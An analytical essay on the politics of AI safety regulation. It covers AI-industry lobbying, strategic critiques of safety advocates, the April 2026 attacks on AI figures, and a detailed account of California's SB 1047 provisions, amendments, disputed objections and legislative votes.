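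Spending rose fastest among the newcomers. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). It spent $3.1 million in 2025 and passed that total within the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia declared $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in that headline is a watchdog group's total, which is higher because of different accounting methods. The older companies started from a much higher level. Meta spent $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2023, Google $3 million and Microsoft $2.3 million.

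These numbers don't show how much was spent on stopping safety bills. SB 1047 was a state bill, and federal disclosures don't cover lobbying in Sacramento. They also don't divide a client's spending by subject. The groups that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on all issues together, according to Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, and nobody knows how much of that concerned AI.

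Many clients were also lobbying on other issues. Between 2023 and 2024 the number of organisations lobbying on AI grew by 64% in health care and by 96% in finance, insurance and property. Nvidia lobbied on export controls and 6G networks. The Recording Industry Association of America, whose members fear AI, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Some of the growth may only be relabelling. The head of Chamber of Progress said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) that anyone who had lobbied on technology had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

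SB 1047 doesn't explain the timing of the lobbying well. The number of organisations lobbying on AI nearly tripled in 2023, the year before Wiener introduced the bill. Andreessen Horowitz also first registered to lobby in Washington before the bill, in the third quarter of 2023, and listed AI among its subjects. That was after the two open letters warning about AI that spring, so someone who blames the warnings could say they drew the firm in. But ChatGPT was also new, and would have given companies a reason to hire lobbyists even without warnings of extinction.

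Later filings support the companies' critics somewhat more. Overriding state AI rules was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). This was organised opposition to state regulation, though the states' rules covered far more than catastrophic risk. Not all the money came from opponents of regulation, since Anthropic outspent OpenAI in 2026 and had backed California's SB 53 in 2025.

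### Opponents without a large financial stake

Many of the bill's opponents were not companies. The policy writer Dean Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, pointed to hundreds of academic researchers who called the bill unworkable. Their main objection, which a researcher could hold without a financial stake in any company, concerned open models. A university laboratory that can't afford to train a large model depends on companies to release theirs, and a company that might be liable for what strangers do with its model has a reason to keep it private.

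Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, agreed with the bill's aim of making developers more accountable. But he said the text overlooked models trained by public bodies, charities or coalitions of researchers. Hugging Face had an interest in the outcome, but Jernite probably would not have begun by endorsing the bill's purpose if he had only wanted to defeat it.

Ball also observed that the bill's supporters had money and organisation. The Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and it set up a separate lobbying arm after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. Hendrycks had co-founded a start-up that might have sold compliance services if the bill had become law. After the press reported this, he announced that he would divest. Anyone who dismisses Li's argument because of a financial tie would have to dismiss Hendrycks's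 as well.

The best-known academic critics are weaker evidence for this reply than the hundreds of less famous ones. Like Li, three others had a commercial stake: Ion Stoica of Berkeley had co-founded the AI company Databricks, Andrew Ng was an entrepreneur as well as a professor, and Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. All four may have been sincere, but their views don't show what people without a stake would have thought.

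Even opponents with no stake in the outcome mostly objected to what the bill did. Ng complained that it regulated a technology instead of its harmful applications, an objection that would have applied even if the bill's sponsors had never mentioned extinction. A few opponents did react to the warnings about extinction. Lofgren wrote that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks", and the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley said it was almost like science fiction to see such a bill, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Lovely thought that opponents brought up existential risk to distract people from the bill's provisions, which polled well. That may be true of a lobbyist, but it seems less likely of Stanley, who went on to ask for a narrower bill about near-term harms.

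Reason also argued that academics and companies had little reason to approach legislators before SB 1047. This is plausible for the professors and fits Weiss-Blatt's account of academics caught off guard. The founders are a mixed case, because someone who signed Y Combinator's letter may have believed all of it and still might have stayed silent if Y Combinator hadn't circulated it.

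## The case that safety advocates chose the wrong strategy

People who share some of safety advocates' fears have also criticized them. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, takes catastrophic risk seriously enough to want rules for frontier models. Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 but thought serious concerns about where AI is heading were legitimate. Both object mainly to the advocates' choice of bills, allies and timing. If they are right, advocates could have issued the same warnings and met less resistance, which would count against the idea that the warnings themselves caused the backlash.

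### Ball's advice after the veto

The day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball published *What Comes After SB 1047?* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He thought the bill tried to do too much. It combined liability for large models, identity checks on data centres' customers, an auditing industry with its own regulator, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. In his view, only the liability rules had received much public debate. He suggested breaking the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency, and predicted that serious work on any one of them would produce "something sensible".

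That forecast has held up fairly well. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require audits or customer checks. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on published plans and incident reports. But SB 53 combined several of Ball's parts in one bill, so legislators shrank the package more than they split it. They may not have needed his advice, since they had already learned from the veto that the larger package would fail.

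Ball also warned advocates about their allies. Rob Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had asked on X whether people worried about extinction should now join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation in backing one omnibus bill. Encode Justice had already recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support SB 1047, and according to Ball some of them dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. He called such a coalition an "unholy alliance" that would turn AI safety into the anti-AI movement its opponents accused it of being. He admitted that it could work, but worried that it would produce bad law, with paperwork for every new use of AI, and that advocates would stop being a voice in favour of technology.

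In June 2026 Ball remarked that policy was overcorrecting towards regulation. If it was, he may have been right about the quality of the rules, but it is hard to argue that the advocates' campaigns left AI less regulated.

### Why the approach of 2023 stopped working

Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that advocates had been too ambitious for the political opening that ChatGPT gave them. He explained why in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (February 2025). In 2023 politicians knew little about AI and admitted it, so experts who could explain the technology could urge caution while doing so. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent safety advocates, and his government later founded an AI safety institute and hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

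By 2025, Leicht thought, politicians believed they already understood AI. They could also look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047 with one search. Advocates now needed political leverage like any other lobby, and they had little. Safety rules polled well, but few voters ranked the subject among their priorities. Republicans associated it with Joe Biden's administration, while Democrats didn't care enough to campaign on it. And the rules cost too much to pass quietly with support from both parties.

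Leicht advised advocates to avoid "poisoned wins", such as broad state bills, another fight like SB 1047, and joint campaigns with environmentalists against data centres. He forecast that opponents would blame the safety movement for every badly drafted state law, and he doubted that such laws would achieve much. Part of this advice has held up poorly. California and New York both passed frontier-model laws that year, and by March 2026 Leicht's plan began with transparency and whistleblower rules at every level of government, including the states. He thought this was "going pretty well".

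Leicht had also warned that a wake-up call short of catastrophe might never come, but something like one came in 2026. Before the midterms, he said in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos had frightened senior officials, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles were now closely involved. He had thought advocates could no longer get this kind of response from officials.

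### A movement that nobody can steer

In September 2025 the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public, and the protest group PauseAI was growing. Leicht responded with *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argued that technical arguments about losing control of AI would draw few people to a movement, so organisers would have to appeal to fears about jobs, the environment and big technology companies. He also argued that a movement needs stable demands, whereas useful safety rules change with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already have had an unworkable central demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore forecast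 that larger causes would take over the movement.

Leicht used Brexit as an example of how a coalition united behind one demand can fail to carry its support over to others. A reader replied on Leicht's newsletter, Threading the Needle, that the Brexit coalition had since reassembled over similar concerns, migration and control, and now argued that elites had thwarted Brexit. The reader thought a movement for a pause could likewise keep expanding its goals and blame AI elites for its failures, but added that this rarely produces good policy.

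Leicht also argued that politicians pay attention to a few thousand angry callers because they take them as a sign of what millions think. Once they learn that donors organised the callers, they may discount even the people who would have called anyway. He believed the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 because senators thought the opposition was genuine. He said administration officials were already watching who funded safety groups and dismissing advice they could trace to the main donors. Experts funded by the same donors would lose credibility too, and would look guilty by association whenever a protester went too far. He preferred small groups that speak for a real constituency, such as the youth group Encode.

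The first serious test of the takeover forecast came in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), Leicht forecast that the bill would fail, and that if a pause did pass, its supporters would trade away the parts that matter for catastrophic risk, perhaps including a ban on chip exports. The debate over *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to the essay, drew attention to a clause in the bill that bans exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against existential risks and other harms from AI. The draft, at least, therefore included something safety advocates wanted. Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026, so Leicht was right about that, but it is not known which provisions would have survived bargaining.

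Leicht also expected the failed pause bill to leave AI politics in a worse state. Moderate Democrats rejected it within hours, using words such as "idiocy". Yet in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. They weren't asking for the Sanders bill, and Leicht distinguishes an indefinite pause from a coordinated slowdown, which he thinks might work. Still, the bill evidently hadn't discredited talk of slowing down.

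The evidence on sponsorship is mixed. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed communication about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". Leicht predicted this accusation, but Andreessen already opposed regulation. In *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht himself credited the defeat of the moratoria to a coalition that ranged from artists in Nashville to AI "doomers" on Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, so the presence of safety advocates had not discredited the coalition.

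Leicht made his largest concession in the same essay. Advocates had introduced Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez to the subject early and influenced how they talked about it, and he wrote that this "sounds a lot like success". But he thought the resulting bill was incoherent. He argued that once AI becomes a major public issue, the state of the economy will influence AI policy more than the facts about AI, and that advocates had hastened this change without being able to control it.

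### Why the "tech right" attacks safety advocates

The "tech right" is the group of investors and executives around Donald Trump, of whom David Sacks was the most prominent in AI policy. Sacks repeatedly attacked effective altruists and safety advocates, although most of them like technology far more than do the populists who want to protect jobs and children from it. In *The Devil You Know* (October 2025), Leicht attributed this to the tech right's position in Trump's coalition, to which it brings expertise, business ties and money, but few votes. If Sacks had dismissed worries about jobs or mental health in the same way, Leicht argued, powerful Republicans would have turned on him. Attacking safety advocates was politically safe because there were, Leicht wrote, "no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators".

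If this is right, the volume of the attacks is weak evidence of how much the advocates had provoked anyone, since the tech right might have singled them out because they were weak. But Leicht inferred this from incentives, not from any testimony by Sacks, and he listed other causes, including feuds within Silicon Valley and the advocates' own mistakes. He also overstated the point about senators. The same essay mentions safety proposals in a bill co-sponsored by Josh Hawley, a Republican, which Leicht discounts as self-promotion.

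His explanation implies that the attacks should become politically riskier once Republicans take up the issue. The White House's voluntary safety agreement with the companies in September 2026 is consistent with that, but also with the simpler explanation that Mythos had frightened officials.

Leicht doubted that Leading the Future, a super PAC with $100 million, could intimidate politicians as the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake had, because few voters cared about cryptocurrency and many would care about AI. The midterms were the first large test of that view. Before the midterms, he also predicted that many candidates would avoid AI as a subject and that Congress would feel compelled to act in 2027, which nobody can judge yet.

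### The argument for a broad base

John Sherman, a video producer who runs the AI Risk Network, was among the angriest readers of Leicht's essay on movements. He asked whether Leicht knew of any successful mass movement "without the 'mass' part". Leicht answered that he welcomed public engagement and objected only to building it strategically. He added that if Sherman was right about the public, nobody would need to build a movement.

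Organisers have deliberately built many successful movements, so that answer is too simple. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK pointed to British abolitionism. A small committee formed in 1787, lobbied Parliament and campaigned among the public at the same time, and Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. The example supports Sherman's case on method but not on speed, because the campaign took twenty years and many safety advocates expect dangerous AI much sooner than that.

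The political case for a broad base starts with the industry's money. Leading the Future claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued there that safety advocates will never match the industry's power unless they ally with constituencies that have power of their own. Leicht disputes the comparison with poor charities fighting tobacco companies, arguing that supporters of AI regulation are well funded and have good access in Washington.

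The two sides mostly agree that extinction has little appeal as a message. The Seismic Foundation found that existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. In March 2026, a protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Seismic data showing that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while messages about extinction increased. The messages didn't prevent this fall, though it doesn't show that they put people off.

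Sherman and McCoy conclude that advocates should begin with jobs, children and data centres, and bring up extinction later. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes uniting people around concern about concentrated power and recruiting in unions, churches and town halls. But Leicht concludes that people who join because they worry about jobs will want jobs policy. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who sees promise in a movement, says climate groups with very different tactics can work together because they all want less warming. She finds no such shared goal among striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and extinction researchers.

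The essay on extinction also reports that the advocacy group ControlAI, with only three people, used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back safety measures publicly. This complicates both positions. The argument can evidently persuade politicians directly even if it doesn't draw large crowds to protests, and Leicht had declared that approach obsolete in the main AI countries.

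### The attacks of April 2026

In early April 2026 Ron Gibson, a local councilman in Indiana who had approved a data centre in his district, woke to 13 gunshots and found a note on his doorstep reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Jasmine Sun's *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) describes the attack. The note suggests anger about a building project, but it doesn't mention extinction or establish who fired or why.

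On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate alight. The authorities allege that less than an hour later the same man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, where police arrested him. Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors allege that the accused, a 20-year-old from Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). They say he carried a document entitled "Your Last Warning". Local News Matters reported that it allegedly called for killing AI executives and investors. According to court filings, he also warned of humanity's "impending extinction".

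He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His lawyer attributed his actions to a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm" and said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). The judge granted a mental health evaluation. In July the court set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His alleged writings tie him to the extinction argument, but no court had ruled on his motive by then.

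Within two days of the first attack, police arrested two other people over shots fired at Altman's house, then released them pending investigation. They reportedly had no connection to the first man, and their motive is unknown.

Safety groups immediately condemned the violence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI said the accused had no role in the group but had posted 34 messages on its public forum over about two years. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, and one had been flagged as "ambiguous", according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026).

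Commentators quickly used the attack to support arguments they already held. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reported that Altman suggested a critical profile in *The New Yorker* may have played a part, though he granted that fear of AI was justified. Sun wrote that she didn't know the attackers' motives and didn't blame safety advocates, but that people should expect inflammatory rhetoric to lead to violence. Transformer argued in favour of a movement, saying that advocates had raised the alarm without first giving people a political outlet for their fear. It noted that decades of climate activism had not produced the violence one would expect if existential warnings reliably radicalised people. One attack isn't enough evidence to decide between these readings, particularly when the accused's mental health is in dispute.

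The attack is relevant to Leicht's forecast that extremists would discredit moderate experts. Safety organisations had feared this before. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the right response to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. But any damage the Altman attack did to the wider cause did not stop senators from both ends of the political spectrum from discussing Jacob Coxon's extinction warning five months later.

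## What California's SB 1047 required and what opponents said it required

Opponents of SB 1047 said it would send founders to prison, end the release of open models and ruin start-ups. If they described the bill correctly, its contents can explain much of the opposition, whatever its sponsors believed about extinction. But legislators kept rewriting the bill, so an objection that was right about one version could be wrong about the next. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists new versions on 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, before the final text of September. The opposition letter from the venture capital industry's association, NVCA (2024), for example, quotes a test of "hazardous capability" that legislators deleted in June.

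### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The dollar figure counted only computing, at average cloud prices when training began, not salaries or other expenses. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the 10^26 operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), so no existing model met the threshold.

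A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data. If it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, it became the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, a state agency could change both compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would only be adjusted for inflation.

The aim was to prevent "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

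- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence
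- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count.

### What a covered developer had to do

A developer whose model met the test would have had to:

1. Before training, secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety.
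2. Before release, test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.
3. Within 30 days of release, and every year after that, send the state attorney general a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.
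4. From 2026, hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report.
5. Report any safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it. Incidents included theft of the model, or the model acting in ways no user had requested, if this increased the risk of critical harm.

The bill protected employees who reported a developer to the attorney general or the labour commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that it was breaking these rules. It also protected employees who reported a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer was breaking no law. This was new, because existing law mainly protected people who reported legal violations (The Markup, 2024). Contractors and unpaid safety advisers had the same protection.

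The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Ordinary injury or property damage was enough for a penalty, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction without either. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), which mostly defends the bill, describes a stricter limit than the bill set, under which the state could not sue until a critical harm had occurred or was imminent.

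### Two invented companies

Suppose a start-up downloads a covered model and spends $5 million on computing to fine-tune it for writing up doctors' notes. This is below the bill's $10 million threshold, so the start-up would not have a developer's duties to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor and report to the state. The same would be true if it trained its own model from scratch for $40 million. The bill could still affect the start-up indirectly, if the original developer kept the model private because releasing it seemed too risky.

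Suppose a large company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $200 million. It would have to follow all five steps. If it discovered that someone had stolen the model, it would have to tell the attorney general within 72 hours. If the thieves then used the model to wreck a power grid, and the company had neglected its own security measures, the state could seek up to $20 million for a first violation or $60 million for a later one, plus damages, which the bill did not cap. To decide whether the company had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether the company had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers.

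### What changed between June and September

Senator Wiener announced most of the changes on 15 August. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill while improving its chances in the Assembly. The June column below follows the text that the Assembly committee proposed on 18 June.

| Provision | June 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | An existing state agency, with a nine-member board |
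| Yearly compliance document | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement under existing law on false documents |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | 3 × 10^25 operations, at any cost | The same, if it costs more than $10 million |
| Shutdown capability | Covered models, plus derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
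| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Safety protocol | Sent to the regulator | Published with redactions |

In the bill, a "derivative" is a copy of a covered model, including some modified copies. Calvin explained the new standard, reasonable care, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors. Reasonable care is the usual test in negligence cases and means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

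The last two changes made the bill stricter. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that the same round of amendments removed the perjury penalty and moved the audits two years earlier, so companies faced less legal risk but more public scrutiny.

### Six objections and the text

| Objection | Was it right about the text at the time? | Later change |
|---|---|---|
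| Founders could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse | No, only for knowingly lying | No perjury penalty from August |
| Open models would need a "kill switch" | Unclear, because the wording was ambiguous | Only models the developer controls |
| The state would license models | No, though one June provision came close | An annual audit instead of a certificate |
| Start-ups would face ruin | Wrong about direct duties for almost all of them | A $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |
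| The standards were vague | Partly | "Reasonable care", with factors for courts |
| Developers would answer for other people's misuse | Yes, within limits | Narrower limits |

Y Combinator made the boldest claim about prison, writing in a letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. The bill's June text did require a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury requires a knowing lie, so an officer who honestly failed to foresee an attack would have committed no crime. Wiener (2024) pointed this out on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, and Brookings later counted the claim as a misrepresentation. Wiener went too far, though, when he said in *‘Little Tech’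 brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) that the bill wasn't going to send anyone to prison, since an officer who deliberately lied could in principle have been imprisoned.

Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful argument in a letter to Wiener on 2 August (a16z, 2024). It said that officers would have to swear to judgements about uncertain risks, and might face charges for omitting a risk. The warning about charges was a prediction about how prosecutors would act. Brookings thought such cases unlikely because perjury charges are rare, though it noted a concern that an ambitious prosecutor could misuse the law. The August amendments ended this dispute.

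The "kill switch" objection was better founded. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* pointed out that developers can't shut down every copy of an open model once other people have downloaded it. The early versions of the bill did not unambiguously limit the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, although Brookings writes that they did. The 5 June version also covered copies on the computers of anyone who operated a large computing cluster, and it seemed to exempt openly licensed models only through a convoluted clause about non-negotiated licences.

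The June amendments were meant to fix this but created a new ambiguity. They limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", and unmodified copies counted as derivatives, but they also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Wiener called the new wording crystal clear, and the committee told open-source developers they could "rest easy". a16z and Brookings both noticed the gap, and it made Brookings hesitate to call Fei-Fei Li's warning about open models a misrepresentation. The objection was sound, and legislators later resolved it by adding the missing words.

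The bill did not require developers to get a licence from the state. "You don't have to get permission from the government," Wiener told a hearing, according to CalMatters. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, had complained in April that developers would need to make a "positive safety determination" before training, but developers would have made that determination themselves. The June version came closer to licensing because, from 2028, it would have barred anyone from releasing a covered model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor. By July, an annual audit had replaced the certificate.

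The Chamber was right about a related problem. The bill let developers exempt a model from most requirements if they could show before training that it would be safe, which is hard to do for a model that doesn't exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed that this was confusing, but it responded by removing the exemption, so every covered model came under the full rules. The Chamber exaggerated when it said the provision stopped companies from training frontier models altogether, since the exemption was optional.

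Opponents who said the bill would ruin start-ups mostly ignored its $100 million threshold, which applied to the computing cost of training a single model. a16z called that limit "largely meaningless" because many AI start-ups had raised more than $100 million, but a company that has raised that much has rarely spent it all on one training run. The firm also cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as evidence of how quickly the bill's coverage would grow. The operations threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and all three had been trained from scratch.

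The firm said the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of cost. Brookings calls this a misreading, but the text in force on 2 August set a compute threshold for fine-tuning with no minimum cost. Smaller companies might have crossed that threshold as computing became cheaper, a risk that the later $10 million minimum removed. The firm was wrong, though, that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law.

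A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, complained that one company might train a model for just above $100 million while a competitor trained an equivalent one six months later for less and escaped regulation. This is a fair criticism of the dollar limit, but it means that falling prices would have let more companies escape regulation over time, whereas a16z expected the limit to cover more of them.

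The remaining dispute about start-ups was over whether large developers would stop releasing models that small companies build on, as opponents expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported the bill, predicted in The Nation (2024) that the damage to AI progress would "fail to materialize". The bill never took effect, so neither forecast was tested.

Some critics who considered the bill's standards vague said developers would have to prove or guarantee that a model was safe, which researchers at Caltech called virtually impossible. This complaint was weak because the bill explicitly said that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty. The stronger complaint, from a16z, was that the bill never explained what the phrase did mean. The final text instead required "reasonable care", a standard with centuries of court decisions behind it, and added four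 factors for judging it.

Some uncertainty remained in the final text. It does not specify how many deaths count as "mass casualties", and its definition of derivatives appears to contain a drafting mistake. The definition includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, but the rest of the bill suggests that legislators meant less than $10 million. Read literally, the definition excludes a copy that someone fine-tuned for $5 million, which leaves it unclear whether the original developer had to guard against that copy's misuse.

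Opponents were right that developers would be held responsible for some misuse by others. Under the 16 May version, a second company could alter a model without limit and the original developer would still be responsible for it. Brookings also acknowledges this problem. In Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the policy scholar Jon Askonas objected to "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training", which fairly described that version. Under the June amendments, responsibility passed to whoever had fine-tuned the model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

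Even so, the Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety up to that limit, which was nearly a third of the computing needed to train a covered model. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). According to leaked figures, GPT-4's training used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Brookings says people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

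The committee addressed this by letting the regulator change the threshold starting in 2027. In August, legislators also narrowed developers' liability by excluding cases where the model had made no material difference to the attacker. That change couldn't satisfy Y Combinator, whose letter said responsibility should rest "with those who abuse these tools". Better drafting would not have settled this disagreement, which was about who should pay for a disaster.

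Supporters made mistakes about the text too. In his letter of 1 July, Wiener wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred, but the bill as it stood at the time allowed penalties before any harm. He also said it applied to developers who did business in California, but as a16z replied, the text contained no such condition, though a court might have inferred one.

### Provisions or beliefs?

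Most of the formal objections give little support to claim 3, that alarming language caused the extra opposition. The seven main sections of a16z's letter are about the bill's provisions and their effects, and the letter never mentions extinction. It calls Wiener's wish to protect Californians "a laudable goal". The trade associations' statement in the committee's analysis is about vagueness, penalties, liability and compliance costs.

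By 18 June, 21 organisations had registered that they opposed the bill or would oppose it unless it was amended. They included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members were unlikely to train a frontier model. Such groups probably followed the Chamber of Commerce, as they might have on any bill about business liability.

These opponents could easily have attacked the warnings, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis with a letter from current and former AI company employees that mentions human extinction, then quoted the 2023 pause letter at length. However, people who write to legislators tend to stick to legal and economic arguments, even when they have other concerns.

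Outside formal letters, some critics attacked the motives behind the bill. The newsletter From the New World said it would "intentionally destroy" the start-up and open-source communities. Brookings quotes another critic who imagined officials jailing developers "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is", which sounds more like hostility between two camps than a disagreement about fine-tuning thresholds. Representative Lofgren and the researcher Kenneth Stanley also objected to the focus on existential risk. Some people clearly reacted to the sponsors' beliefs, but we can't tell how many from a few quotations.

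The sponsors' beliefs may also have caused opposition indirectly, by influencing what went into the bill. Someone who fears losing control of a model has a particular reason to require a way to shut it down, while a sponsor who worried only about hackers might have left that out. The shutdown requirement constantly worried open-source developers. Yet after legislators limited it to models under the developer's control, *Open Letter*, an appeal to Newsom, still warned that the bill would stifle open-source development. By then the main threat to open models was liability for releasing a dangerous one, which would concern developers regardless of why the sponsors had proposed it.

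The prison claim is the hardest to attribute to the bill's contents, because no version punished honest mistakes with jail. Distrust of the sponsors may have made the claim easier to believe. But opponents of ordinary technology laws also exaggerate. Wiener said they had done so about California's privacy law, which was unrelated to extinction.

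## How legislators voted on SB 1047 and on the laws that followed

SB 1047 won all ten recorded votes that California legislators held on it between April and August 2024. If warnings of catastrophe had turned politicians against safety rules, who voted no, and when, should show some sign of it. The table gives the totals from the legislature's records, as reproduced by CalMatters, with Democrats marked D and Republicans R.

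| Date in 2024 | Vote | Ayes | Noes | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 (all D) | 0 | 2 (both R) |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 (9 D, 2 R) | 0 | 5 (2 D, 3 R) |
| 6 May | Senate Appropriations Committee, procedural | 7 (5 D, 2 R) | 0 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 (all D) | 0 | 2 (both R) |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 (30 D, 2 R) | 1 (R) | 7 (2 D, 5 R) |
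| 18 June | Assembly Privacy Committee | 8 (all D) | 0 | 3 (all R) |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 (all D) | 1 (R) | 2 (both R) |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 (all D) | 3 (all R) | 1 (R) |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 (46 D, 2 R) | 16 (7 D, 9 R) | 15 (9 D, 6 R) |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 | 1 |

The vote on 6 May only moved the bill to the committee's suspense file, where costly bills wait until the committee decides which may go on. LegiScan's *Roll Call* lists both Republicans as voting aye. But neither voted when the committee decided on the bill ten days later, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047*.

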